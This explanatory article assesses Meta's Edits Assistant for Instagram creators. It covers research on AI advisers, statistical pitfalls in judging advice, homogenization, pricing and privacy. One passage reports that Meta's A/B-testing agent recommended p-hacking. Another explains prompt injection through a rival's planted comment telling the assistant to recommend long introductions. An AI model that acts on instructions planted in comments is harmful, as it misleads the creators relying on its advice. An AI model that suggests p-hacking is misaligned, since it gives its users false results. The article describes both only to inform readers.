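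A higher save rate also doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. Shares are more relevant to reach because they can bring in new viewers, but the reported difference in shares was only 2%.

A fair test would give the assistant to a random half of a group of creators and compare the reach of the two halves. The comparison should include creators who had access but never opened the chat, because leaving them out would compare the most motivated members of one half with everyone in the other. Meta could run this test easily, since it controls who gets the feature.

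### Trials of other AI advisers

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this kind with 640 small business owners in Kenya. In 2023, the researchers gave a randomly chosen half access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then a new language model from OpenAI. The adviser answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide. The researchers then surveyed both groups four times over two months about their revenue and profit.

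On average, the adviser in the trial had no detectable effect on the businesses' results. The main estimate was a gain of 0.05 standard deviations, a unit based on how much those results varied, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.16, so there may have been a small benefit or none. But owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median before the trial did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while the others did about 15% better. The evidence for the loss was stronger than the evidence for the gain, whose confidence interval included zero.

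The researchers first thought the weaker owners had asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gives a different explanation: both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but acted on different parts of it. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the researchers' summary in MIT Sloan Management Review, says the weaker owners were more likely to follow generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or spending more on advertising. The stronger owners chose ideas that suited their business. For example, one car-wash owner started selling cold sodas to waiting customers.

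A creator can get generic advice too, such as using trending audio or opening with a question. The researchers suggest giving an AI adviser more of the user's own business data so it can filter out advice that doesn't fit. Edits Assistant does this with Instagram statistics, and language models have improved a great deal since 2023, so there is reason to expect better results than in Kenya. But the creator still has to choose which suggestions to follow, and the trial suggests this choice matters a lot.

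Later work is more encouraging but less directly relevant. In *Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026), entrepreneurship students who practiced with an AI tool scored 67.6% on their final business plans, compared with 60.5% for those who didn't. Only 16 of the 52 students compared were in the control group, and a good score on a business plan doesn't guarantee customers.

The experiment with the setting most like Instagram's tested AI-written video titles. *The Value of AI-Generated Metadata for UGC Platforms* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) studied about two million people who posted on an Asian short-video network over two weeks in August 2023. A randomly chosen half could use titles that an AI model wrote from frames of their videos. Access to these titles raised "valid watches" by 1.6%. For most videos, a valid watch is a view of at least seven seconds.

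Viewers rarely noticed the titles. The gain came largely from videos that would otherwise have had no title, because a title helped the recommendation system find suitable viewers. For videos that would have had a title anyway, the researchers estimate that the AI version reduced valid watches by 37.9%. Videos did better when their makers heavily rewrote the AI's suggestion, but makers who chose to rewrite more may have taken more care over their titles and also made better videos.

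If Edits Assistant's captions work like the 2023 tool's titles, they will help most when the creator would otherwise have left the caption blank. Today's models probably write better titles than that tool did, so the loss may be a different size with Edits Assistant.

Creators also compete for the same viewers, so advice that helps one creator could do little for creators as a group if everyone gets it. *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) simulated a network in which GPT-4 planned three days of posts for some or all creators. Average watch time was 9.67 seconds with the AI planner and 9.68 with a fixed template. Revenue from viewers' gifts rose by 3.6%, less than the usual variation between runs. The viewers were software following rules set by the researchers, so the simulation is weak evidence of how real people would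 respond.

### One hit can create a pattern

Without a trial of Edits Assistant, creators have to judge its advice by their own results. Suppose that a creator has published 20 reels, half of which use a question as the hook. The figures are invented:

| Hook | Views | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Nine reels at 8,000, one at 48,000 | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| No question | Ten reels at 9,000 | 9,000 | 9,000 |

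Reels with a question have a mean view count a third higher than reels without one, but a slightly lower median, because one hit raises the mean, as with the greenhouse reels. If the creator picked one reel at random from each group, the reel without a question would have more views nine times out of ten.

The mean can still matter to a creator who cares about total views. They might accept nine slightly weaker reels in exchange for one big hit, if question hooks make hits more likely. One hit isn't enough evidence of that, because if the hook made no difference, the hit would still be a question reel half the time. Even if three of the 20 reels were hits, all three would be question reels about one time in ten by luck.

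### Looking for many patterns

The risk of finding a false pattern grows when an assistant checks many features at once, such as length, subject, music and posting time. Suppose it checks 20 features, none of which affects views. At the common 5% significance level, each check has a 5% chance of finding a difference that is only luck. The chance that all 20 checks find nothing is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false pattern is about 64%.

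This calculation treats the checks as independent. Real checks overlap (for example, a creator's longer reels may also be the ones posted on weekends), so the exact chance would differ.

The potter in the earlier example had eight reels. The four that opened on a finished pot all had lower skip rates than the four that opened on wet clay. There are 70 ways to divide eight reels into two groups of four, and only two of them completely separate the high and low skip rates, so a split this clean would happen by chance about 3% of the time. This is fairly good evidence if the potter set out to compare opening shots. But if a chatbot tried 20 ways of dividing the reels and reported the best one, the chance of at least one clean split would be about 44%. The table would look the same in both cases, so a creator can't tell how strong the evidence is without knowing how many comparisons the software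 made.

Meta's researchers found this problem in a different AI agent, which helps employees analyze A/B tests (experiments that show different versions of a product to different users). *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent sometimes recommended p-hacking, which means changing an analysis until the result looks significant. For example, it suggested removing days with unfavorable results. Some employees also asked it to find any seven-day period with a significant result. Such a search used to take an analyst hours, but the agent could do it in seconds.

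Meta now audits the agent's sessions for these searches. Ordinary code also calculates every number in the agent's reports, and the language model only selects which calculations to run. The agent's answers were noticeably less accurate on a question-and-answer forum, where it didn't have to follow a fixed report format. Meta may use similar safeguards in Edits Assistant, but the launch coverage doesn't mention any.

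### Why a weaker video usually follows a hit

A creator might also judge the advice by whether the next reel does better than the last. This is unreliable because exceptional results usually involve some luck, and the next reel is unlikely to have as much. Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean.

Suppose a creator's reels get 48,000 views one time in ten and 8,000 otherwise, purely by chance. After a hit, the next reel has a 90% chance of getting 8,000, whatever the assistant recommends. A creator who asked how to repeat the hit would probably conclude that the advice was bad.

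The opposite mistake is likely after a bad week, when people often look for help. The assistant could then get credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. If a creator's reels usually get between 5,000 and 11,000 views and the latest got 5,000, the next will probably do better even if the creator ignores the assistant. The Kenyan trial avoided this problem because struggling owners in both groups had the same chance of recovering.

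A hit may bring new followers who watch the next reel, so views may not fall all the way back to their earlier level. A fairer comparison is between a typical month before the creator started taking the advice and a typical month after, leaving out the reel that prompted the creator's first question to the assistant.

### How reliably AI models analyze data

These problems would affect a human analyst too, but language models can also give different answers to the same question about the same data. Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026), in *One Run Is Not Enough*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o a set of university data science questions 100 times each. In some of the harder categories, it succeeded and failed almost equally often. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, but *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested six models on one dataset and also found that results varied between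 runs with identical settings.

A more recent model did better, though a single answer could still mislead. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets. They ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't have affected the answer, then another 100 times on data shuffled to remove any real relationship.

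For five datasets, the model's answers were consistently yes on the real data and different on the shuffled data. For another five, its average answer was no, although a single run could still produce a yes. For the last, its answers tended towards yes but were too similar to those for shuffled data. The model's stated confidence was a poor indicator of how stable its conclusions were.

A creator who pastes figures into a chatbot can try a simple version of this test. The potter, for example, could paste the table again with the skip rates in random order. If the chatbot explains the shuffled numbers just as confidently, its first explanation deserves less trust. Shuffling the figures wouldn't work with Edits Assistant, which gets them directly from the account.

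The wording of a question can also affect an AI's answer. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) collected 4,946 AI analyses of three datasets, using Claude 4.5 and Qwen3 models. They told some models that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to keep exploring until they found support for it. The encouraged models were 34 to 66 percentage points more likely to report support, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible had a much smaller effect. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that AI agents with opposing prior beliefs often reached opposing conclusions from the same data.

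Human experts disagree too. Bertran and his coauthors took one of their datasets from an earlier study of red cards in soccer, in which 20 of 29 research teams found significant evidence of bias against dark-skinned players and the other nine did not.

For a creator, "Did question hooks change my skip rate?" is therefore a safer question than "Show me why my question hooks work." Asking again in a new chat is also worthwhile if the daily limit allows it. If the two answers conflict, neither is a good basis for changing what to film. Better models should make fewer mistakes in the analysis, but they will still be limited by how much information 20 reels contain.

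### Getting better evidence

A creator may need many reels to tell whether the advice works. If question hooks raise views by 20%, and the standard deviation of the creator's view counts is half their average, the creator would need about 98 reels with question hooks and 98 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. At two reels a week, that would take nearly two years, during which the audience and the recommendation system would probably change.

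Skip rates are easier to test because every viewer provides some information. Under the same standard, detecting a drop from 40% to 36% would take about 2,300 viewers for each version of a reel. But the result would apply only to that reel, and the same hook might not work on another subject.

Edits can also compare up to three reels side by side, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in June in *Meta adds expanded analytics and AI restyle options to Edits*. The comparison can help a creator see where two retention curves separate, but three reels are far too few to establish a general rule.

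Comparisons with similar accounts could provide much more data. Suppose Meta checked, in each of 500 baking accounts, whether reels with question hooks had a higher median than its other reels. If hooks made no difference, about 250 accounts would show an advantage for questions, and the number would usually fall between 228 and 272. A result of 300 would be hard to explain by chance. Comparing reels within each account matters because the accounts that use questions may be larger. Even then, a rule that holds for most bakers might not hold for a particular one. Meta's description of the assistant mentions Instagram trends but not this kind of comparison.

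Trial reels are useful for testing reach because Instagram shows them first to people who don't follow the creator. Small audiences make the results less reliable, as do the limits described earlier, such as Instagram's control over who sees each version. If a creator tests two equally good hooks with 300 viewers each, their skip rates would still differ by four percentage points or more about three times in ten.

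A creator could also test the assistant's advice as a whole. Before each of the next 20 reels, they would write down their own idea, ask the assistant for another and toss a coin to decide which to film. They would decide in advance how to compare the results, such as by views after seven days. Without the coin toss, they might use the assistant only when out of ideas, and would then be comparing its suggestions with their own best work.

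With about ten reels of each kind and the same variation in views as before, this test would reliably detect only a difference of roughly 60% or more. If 20 creators ran it and pooled their results, comparing each reel only with others by the same creator, they could detect a difference as small as about 14%.

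## Will shared advice make videos more alike?

Even if the assistant helps individual creators, it could make Instagram as a whole less varied. Hutchinson raised this objection on launch day, writing that because the recommendations draw partly on trends, they could make more content "feel generic and homogenized, assuming all creators follow similar automated advice". The Verge has raised a similar question about platforms telling everyone how to optimize.

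No one has yet publicly measured how the assistant affects the variety of reels. The objection that it will make them more alike assumes that many creators will use it, that it will steer them towards the same trends, and that they will follow its advice. It also assumes that each creator's personal data won't make the advice different enough to matter.

### How many creators follow the advice

The launch coverage doesn't include the number of creators who use Edits Assistant. The assistant is free up to the daily limit, which should help it spread, but Meta released it only in the United States. Creators on other networks have their own advisers, which add variety only if they give different advice. YouTube's Ask Studio, for example, became available on all Android phones and iPhones in November, as Hutchinson reported in *YouTube expands AI-powered creative chatbot to all mobile users*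 (2026).

Creators who use the assistant won't always do what it suggests. Suppose 30% of creators use it and follow its advice for half of their reels. If all creators post equally often, the advice shapes 15% of reels. Shared advice can make two reels more alike only if it shaped both, and the chance of that for two randomly chosen reels is 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%.

| Share of reels that follow the advice | Chance that two random reels both do |
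|---|---|
| 15% | 2% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 60% | 36% |
| 100% | 100% |

Doubling the share of reels that follow the advice quadruples the share of pairs in which both reels follow it, so the size of the effect depends heavily on Hutchinson's condition that all creators follow the advice. The effect could be too small to notice if 15% of reels follow it and obvious if 60% do.

The calculation understates the effect if the assistant also makes reels more like the trends that other creators are copying without its help. The calculation also averages over all of Instagram, so someone who mostly watches baking videos could notice a change much earlier if bakers adopt the assistant faster than other creators.

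### Trends and personal data

The Next Web reported in June that the assistant draws on Instagram trends and can flag trending audio, so many creators might hear about the same clip in the same week. But some answers may not use trends at all, such as an explanation of why viewers left a reel early.

Meta's main answer to the worry about sameness is that the assistant fits its advice to each account. Begeek describes this as a promise of personal feedback instead of generic tips. Tailored advice should at least keep creators' subjects different. In Meta's own example, the assistant pointed @turnipvegan towards greenhouse videos and away from recipes. Many food accounts post recipes, so following that advice may have made Instagram slightly more varied.

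Personal data may do less to keep videos different in form. Suppose a baker, a potter and a mechanic all ask why people leave their reels in the first three seconds. The assistant might tell the baker to open with the finished loaf, the potter with the finished pot and the mechanic with the running engine. Each answer fits the account, but all three reels would have the same structure, with the result shown first. This could happen often, because the assistant uses the same measures for every account.

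Advice based on past results could also make a single creator's videos more alike. If the assistant keeps recommending whatever did best, a creator's next ten reels may all resemble their last hit, even if they differ from other creators' reels.

Meta also says that creative decisions stay with the creator. That keeps videos varied only if creators make different choices, and the experiments described below suggest that people often don't.

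### Copying before the assistant

Creators copied each other long before they could ask an AI for advice, and Instagram encouraged it. Edits already had templates, and NISM's *Instagram’s Latest Power Move for Creators* describes the app's inspiration feed as focused on trending content. In April 2026, Westervelt promised easier ways for creators to trade "creative building blocks" through Edits.

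Instagram was also giving creators shared advice without a chatbot. Less than a week before the assistant's release, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Instagram chief shares algorithm insights and posting tips* on a series of videos in which Mosseri suggested ways to improve results. Everyone who watched got the same tips, so they were less personal than the assistant's advice.

The right comparison is therefore with creators who already follow trends and public tips. The assistant could make their videos more alike or less alike. With the assistant's help, a creator who would have copied the week's most popular joke might instead get an idea from a question in their own comments. Another creator who had planned something strange might copy the joke because the assistant suggested it.

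The assistant could also speed up copying. A person may need to see a trend several times before noticing it, but software can show it to thousands of creators on the same day. Viewers would then see more versions around the same time, even if the total number of copies stayed the same.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most studies of AI and variety compare texts using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model produces for a text, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. Researchers treat each list as an arrow and calculate the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

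cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the arrows. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a score near 0 means the texts have little in common.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose one hook has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.8). Both arrows have length 1, so the similarity is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. A third hook with the embedding (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0 to the first. To measure the variety of a whole group, researchers average the similarity scores of all its pairs, of which there are 1,225 in a group of 50 texts.

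The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a comparison. Two bread recipe scripts will score higher than a bread recipe and a joke about airports, even if the two bakers have never seen each other's work.

With video, researchers can compare the words using transcripts and the frames using image embeddings, and they can check directly whether two reels use the same audio clip or cut at the same moments. Reporting these measures separately is better than combining them in one score, because two reels of people lip-syncing the same joke in different kitchens have identical audio but different pictures.

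### Experiments on writing

The best-known experiment is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI Enhances Individual Creativity but Reduces the Collective Diversity of Novel Content*. They asked 293 people to each write a story of about eight sentences. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and others could get up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had help.

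Readers rated stories higher when the writers had access to AI ideas, and the less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more similar to each other, as measured by embeddings. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) calls this a social dilemma, because each writer has a reason to use the AI even though the group loses variety. Creators would face the same dilemma if the assistant's advice worked.

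The experiment nearly met the conditions of Hutchinson's objection. The writers with AI access all had the same model, they wrote on a few assigned topics, and the model had no personal data about them. Their stories became more alike even though they had full control over the final version, as creators do over a reel.

Other studies mostly agree. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as GPT-4 essays did. That comparison is less relevant to Edits Assistant because nobody edited the AI's essays or added their own ideas.

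*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis of earlier studies, found that people working with AI produced less varied work than people working alone. The difference was large, at 0.86 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 1.33), and fell to 0.66 without one outlier. The estimate is based on only six comparisons in four studies, with 1,017 participants.

*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result from an experiment in which more than 800 people thought of creative uses for everyday objects. Participants first saw examples from earlier participants, from ChatGPT or from both, and their own ideas then became examples for later participants. Groups that saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas than groups that saw only human ones, although the individual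 ideas were no more creative.

The difference may come from the comparison group. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who had no suggestions. In the later experiment, everyone saw examples, so people without AI could still copy each other. That is closer to Instagram, where creators without the assistant still see trending reels in their feeds. But the participants saw the AI's ideas as examples and didn't ask it what to do next, so the experiment only partly models the assistant.

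*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier studies tested only a few fixed combinations of AI agents, tasks and users. It treats the loss of variety as depending on a tool's design and examines which design choices can prevent it.

### Similar answers from different models

Using different AI models might not solve the problem. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

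Some of the examples could have come from a creator's chat. Two models gave the same motto for a social media page about success, wealth and self-help: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." Both were versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, so the match isn't very surprising. But models from DeepSeek and OpenAI also shared some phrases when describing a collection of phone cases.

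In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores make the problem look worse than it is. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for random pairs of answers, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Such pairs usually answer different requests, so we would expect them to differ.

Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. Two answers can therefore score high just because they share a topic and style. However, pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often as these did, so shared topic and style don't explain all of the convergence.

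Newer models also gave similar answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, about 80% of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that metaphor since ancient Greece, and without human answers to the same request, it's impossible to say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's. The researchers tried to collect human answers online but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

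So a high similarity score is weak evidence that AI advice is replacing more varied human ideas. But the river result is a reason to be careful with a model's first suggestion. If thousands of creators ask for a metaphor about time and accept the first answer, most will get the same metaphor.

### Ways to keep more variety

Changing the instructions can make a model's answers more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of their request, including one that told the model to be a poet known for startling images and one that told it to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. All five increased variety by most embedding measures. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers the researchers could classify to about 35%.

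The number of distinct ideas barely changed. The researchers' "effective number" of ideas, which gives common ideas more weight than rare ones, rose from 3.3 to about 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So asking Edits Assistant for something unusual may change the wording more than the idea.

*Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) argues for another option, which is to give the AI different characters. A creator's data could have a similar effect in Edits Assistant, since the model starts with different information for each account. But the data won't add much variety if the model still makes the same few recommendations.

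Meta could also limit how often the assistant recommends the same trend. If 10,000 dance creators ask for audio on the same day, the assistant could spread its suggestions over 50 suitable clips instead of giving everyone the most popular one. Some creators would then get a less popular clip, so Meta would have to decide whether variety was worth a possible loss of views.

### From writing to short video

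The findings on writing apply most directly to the hooks, captions and scripts that the assistant drafts. They apply less to a finished reel, where the creator's face, voice, home and skill also matter. Two comedians can perform the same script very differently. But reels can also become alike in ways a study of stories can't detect, for example if everyone uses the same song or cuts to the finished dish after one second.

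The experiments also gave many people the same task, while creators choose their own subjects. A knitter and a car mechanic who use the same assistant will still make different videos. Videos are more likely to lose variety when creators share a subject, because those creators have similar audiences and may ask nearly identical questions.

Creators also have a stronger reason than participants in a writing experiment to make their work different, because their viewers may get bored and leave. The assistant could detect this in the retention figures and recommend something else, but only after many similar reels have appeared. Before that, it could strengthen a trend by recommending it, since each creator who follows the advice makes the trend look more popular to the next one who asks.

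### A study of reels

Outside researchers could start by comparing the assistant's answers. They could ask 50 bakers to each write down an idea for their next reel, then ask Edits Assistant for one the same day. A chatbot without account data would supply another 50 ideas. If the assistant's ideas were as alike as the chatbot's, account data would not be adding much variety. The bakers' own ideas would provide the human comparison that the Hivemind research lacks, as long as the bakers hadn't asked a chatbot for them.

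This would test the advice but not its effect on what people post. To estimate that effect, researchers could compare reels from the United States and Canada before and after the American release on September 30. If average similarity rose from 0.40 to 0.44 in the United States and from 0.40 to 0.43 in Canada, the estimated effect would be 0.01. The estimate would be uncertain because trends cross borders, Canadian creators can copy American reels, and few American creators may have used the assistant in its first months.

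Meta could answer this question with a randomized trial. It would need to randomize whole communities, such as sourdough bakers or watch repairers, because creators without the assistant might copy others in their community who have it. One group of communities would get the normal assistant, another a version without trend data, and a third only the existing inspiration feed. Comparing the first two groups would show how much of any effect came from trend data, and the third would provide a baseline for ordinary copying.

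Meta would measure how much the similarity of each community's reels changed over several months, both between creators and within each creator's own work. If these changes normally varied between communities with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 63 communities in each of two groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.01 between the groups. Researchers should also ask viewers whether the reels feel more alike, since a real difference of 0.01 may be too small to notice.

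## What does it cost, what happens to the data, and whose interests does it serve?

Creators can send Edits Assistant a limited number of requests a day for free. Meta didn't say at launch what the limit was. Subscribers to Meta One, the company's family of paid plans, get a higher limit, but Meta's descriptions don't make clear which plans include it.

### The prompt limit

Mosseri gave the likely reason for the limit in July 2026, before the assistant came out. According to *Instagram will charge for AI access* (Hutchinson, 2026), he said in a weekly Q&A that AI models "are very expensive to run" and that Instagram had to "either throttle people or ask them to pay". Meta both limits use of Edits Assistant and asks people to pay.

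The limit matters most to creators who check the assistant's answers, because every check uses a prompt. Suppose the baker asks why the flatbread reel did well, then which videos the assistant compared it with, then what the median was, and finally repeats the first question in a new chat. If the limit were five prompts, those four would leave one for planning the next video. A creator who is short of prompts will probably skip the checks first. Looking up simple facts in Insights saves prompts. Asking several questions in one message also does, if Meta counts messages rather than the work each one requires.

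Meta tells people who reach the free daily limit on its AI features to upgrade or wait and try again. But that guidance covers image and video generation and a reasoning mode in the Meta AI app, so the rules in Edits may differ.

### Meta One's plans and prices

Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) gives starting prices of $2.99 a month for single-app plans, $7.99 for personal bundles and $14.99 for creator and business bundles. According to Bell's *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'* (2026), the most expensive plan costs $499 a month.

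| Plan | Price a month | AI usage | Storage for Edits projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Plus | $2.99 | – | – |
| Instagram Plus or Facebook Plus | $3.99 each | – | – |
| Meta One Core | $7.99 | More | – |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 in tests | Expanded | – |
| Meta One Essential | $14.99 | More | 3 TB |
| Meta One Advanced | $49.99 in tests | Even more | 6 TB |
| Meta One Expert | – | Expanded | 15 TB |
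| Meta One Max | $499 | Maximum | 30 TB |
| Edits Plus | No price as of October 21 | Additional | 200 GB |

The plan names, AI allowances and most of the storage figures come from Meta, whose list has no prices. The starting prices are almost certainly for Core and Essential, which offer the least in their groups, and the $499 price is almost certainly for Max, which offers the most. The single-app prices come from MediaPost's *Meta Eyes New Subscription Ecosystem For Social, AI, Creators, Business*.

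The two test prices are less certain. Fox Business' *Meta rolls out paid subscription plans for Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp* reported $19.99 for the higher personal plan when Meta was preparing to test it outside the United States. BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* gave $49.99 for Advanced and $14.99 for Essential in Saudi Arabia, Morocco, Thailand and Bangladesh. The Essential price matches the later American starting price, so the other test prices may have carried over too. Expert's price should be between those of Advanced and Max.

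Meta's help pages still describe Meta One as in limited testing, and the options vary by location and account type. Meta also warns that Premium subscribers may not get all of its features. Creators can check the benefits on screen before they pay.

### Which plans raise the limit

Meta's plan list doesn't mention Edits Assistant or confirm that any plan raises its limit. The list describes creators' AI allowances in terms of generating images and videos, and the only adviser it names is Facebook's creator assistant. Essential subscribers can use that assistant more, and the more expensive business and creator plans include Essential's benefits. The AI allowances are monthly, while Edits Assistant's limit is daily, so a creator can't work out how many extra prompts a plan would provide.

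Edits Plus is the plan most likely to raise the limit. In a statement quoted in *Meta shares more information on Edits Plus subscriptions* (Hutchinson, 2026), Meta says the plan unlocks "additional cloud storage and AI usage". But when the article appeared on October 21, storage was the only specific benefit Meta had listed. Meta says people can subscribe with a personal or professional creator account, but doesn't mention business accounts in that statement, so a bakery with one would need to check that it's eligible before counting on the plan.

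None of the plans in Meta's list offers unlimited AI use. Even Max comes with a "maximum monthly AI usage allowance".

Essential costs about $180 a year and Max nearly $6,000. A creator who earns $20 from each sale would need nine extra sales a year to pay for Essential. More prompts are a weak reason to subscribe without evidence that the assistant increases reach. Some creators may get more value from the badge, storage or protection against impersonators.

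Creators who like to analyze their own figures may find the benefits of Advanced more useful. It lets them export Instagram statistics to a spreadsheet, see older results and compare their account with similar ones. The potter could then give a whole table to any chatbot and repeat the analysis within that chatbot's usage limits. But Advanced would cost about $600 a year at the test price, and the potter can copy eight skip rates by hand for free.

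### What the assistant reads

Meta already has most of the data that Edits Assistant uses, because it collects a reel's statistics and comments whether or not the creator opens the chat. The main new data is what creators type into the chat.

A creator might mention the price of a product, the terms of a sponsorship or a plan to move to YouTube. Such details can improve the advice, as with the cabinetmaker's orders, but they also give Meta information about the business that it may not have had before.

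The assistant also draws on information about other people, including the comments they write and the interests of the creator's audience. Someone who writes under a running coach's reel that their knee still hurts after surgery probably expects the coach to read it, but may not expect an AI model to analyze it. Even if the comment is already public, software can make it much easier to collect what one person has written under dozens of reels. It is unclear whether Edits Assistant answers questions about individual commenters.

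Someone could also manipulate the advice through comments. Language models sometimes follow instructions in text they are only supposed to analyze, a weakness called prompt injection. A rival could post a comment telling the assistant to recommend long introductions, for example. Meta may have protections against this, but a creator who gets strange advice can check the comments for such instructions.

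### Storage, training and ads

The App Store's *Edits* listing links to Meta's general terms and Instagram's privacy policy. How Meta's terms and policies apply to creators' conversations with Edits Assistant is unconfirmed, including whether Meta stores the conversations, trains AI models on them or uses them to choose ads.

In October 2025, Meta announced a policy of using people's conversations with its AI features to personalize ads and recommendations. It is unconfirmed whether this policy covers Edits Assistant, which Meta previewed eight months later. The policy would cover the assistant if it applies to all of Meta's AI features, but might not if it applies only to the Meta AI chatbot.

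A chat requires some storage because the assistant uses earlier messages to answer follow-up questions. Creators would want to know how long Meta keeps those messages after the chat ends, who can read them and whether deleting a chat removes every copy.

Training is a separate concern for people who make a living from original ideas, because if a model learned from their unpublished scripts, those scripts could influence its suggestions to other creators. One script among millions would probably have little effect, but a new format that hundreds of creators discussed with the assistant could have more, and might spread before any of them had published it.

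Using conversations for ads would often be harmless. A baker who asks about oven videos might see more ads for ovens. It would be more sensitive if a creator mentioned debts or an illness while explaining why they need more views. "Recommendations" here means the posts Instagram shows a person, not how widely it distributes that person's own reels.

Paying probably doesn't provide more privacy, since none of the benefits in Meta's plan list concerns the privacy of AI conversations.

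Creators can still get useful advice without sharing much. The cabinetmaker could write that videos about kitchens bring in the right customers, and leave out the customers' names and what they paid. A creator negotiating with a sponsor could ask which past videos held viewers longest without naming the company. Another chatbot isn't necessarily safer, because its provider has its own rules on storing conversations and training on them.

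### How Meta earns money from creators

Advertising is Meta's main business. The Keyword's *meta launches paid plans across its apps* (2026) reported ad revenue of $55 billion in the latest quarter, up from $41 billion. Meta also planned $125 billion to $145 billion of capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI, so it has good reason to look for other income. CBS News describes Instagram's subscription as a way to make Meta less dependent on ads.

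Subscriptions are probably a small part of Meta's revenue so far. In September, Meta reported 15 million Meta One subscriptions and trials. If each brought in $14.99 a month, they would total about $675 million a quarter, or 1.2% of ad revenue. The real figure could be higher if many businesses buy the expensive plans, or lower because of the trials and cheaper plans.

These figures suggest that the assistant is worth more to Meta for the videos it leads to than for sales of extra prompts. In the launch post quoted by Reuters, Meta said it would keep adding features to help small businesses and creators with marketing, content creation and "optimization". The Next Web wrote that Meta's motive was to keep creators away from outside tools. That is the reporter's interpretation, though it fits Meta's incentives.

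### Where interests coincide and where they part

Meta and creators both benefit from reels that people want to watch. A better opening can bring a creator more followers and keep viewers on Instagram, where Meta can show them ads. Bad advice would also hurt Meta, since creators might stop using the assistant or post less.

But Meta benefits from all viewing on Instagram, while a creator benefits from views of their own reels. If a viewer watches one baker instead of another for the same length of time, Meta's ad revenue may not change. Advice that makes Instagram more popular could therefore benefit Meta even if a particular creator gains nothing.

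Meta's interests and the creator's conflict more directly over how often to post, because Meta gets more videos to show while the creator does all the extra work. Suppose a creator makes three reels a week, each of which takes five hours and gets 10,000 views. If they made six, the average might fall to 7,000. Their weekly total would still rise from 30,000 to 42,000, so an adviser that considered only total views would recommend six. But the three extra reels would add only 12,000 views for 15 more hours of work, or 800 views an hour, compared with 2,000 before.

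Meta's interests and a creator's can also differ when the creator would do better on another platform. Edits Assistant has only Instagram data, so it has little basis for telling a creator that a video would earn more on YouTube. Its advice could therefore be one-sided even if Meta never intended it to be.

Meta's prices for links are clearer evidence of a conflict. A potter with an online shop wants viewers to leave Instagram and buy a pot, but Meta lists clickable links in posts and reels as a paid benefit in its subscription plans. Advanced subscribers can add them to up to four posts and four reels a month, and Max subscribers to up to 12 of each. If the potter makes $25 on each pot, two extra sales a month would cover the test price of Advanced, so the links could still be a good purchase.

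Chasing views can also damage a creator's reputation. A dietitian might double their views by claiming that one food cures tiredness, but lose the trust of paying clients. None of the measures Meta names would show that loss. The problem here is mainly the limits of what the assistant can measure, because Meta doesn't clearly benefit from such a video either. Misleading health claims can put off viewers and advertisers.

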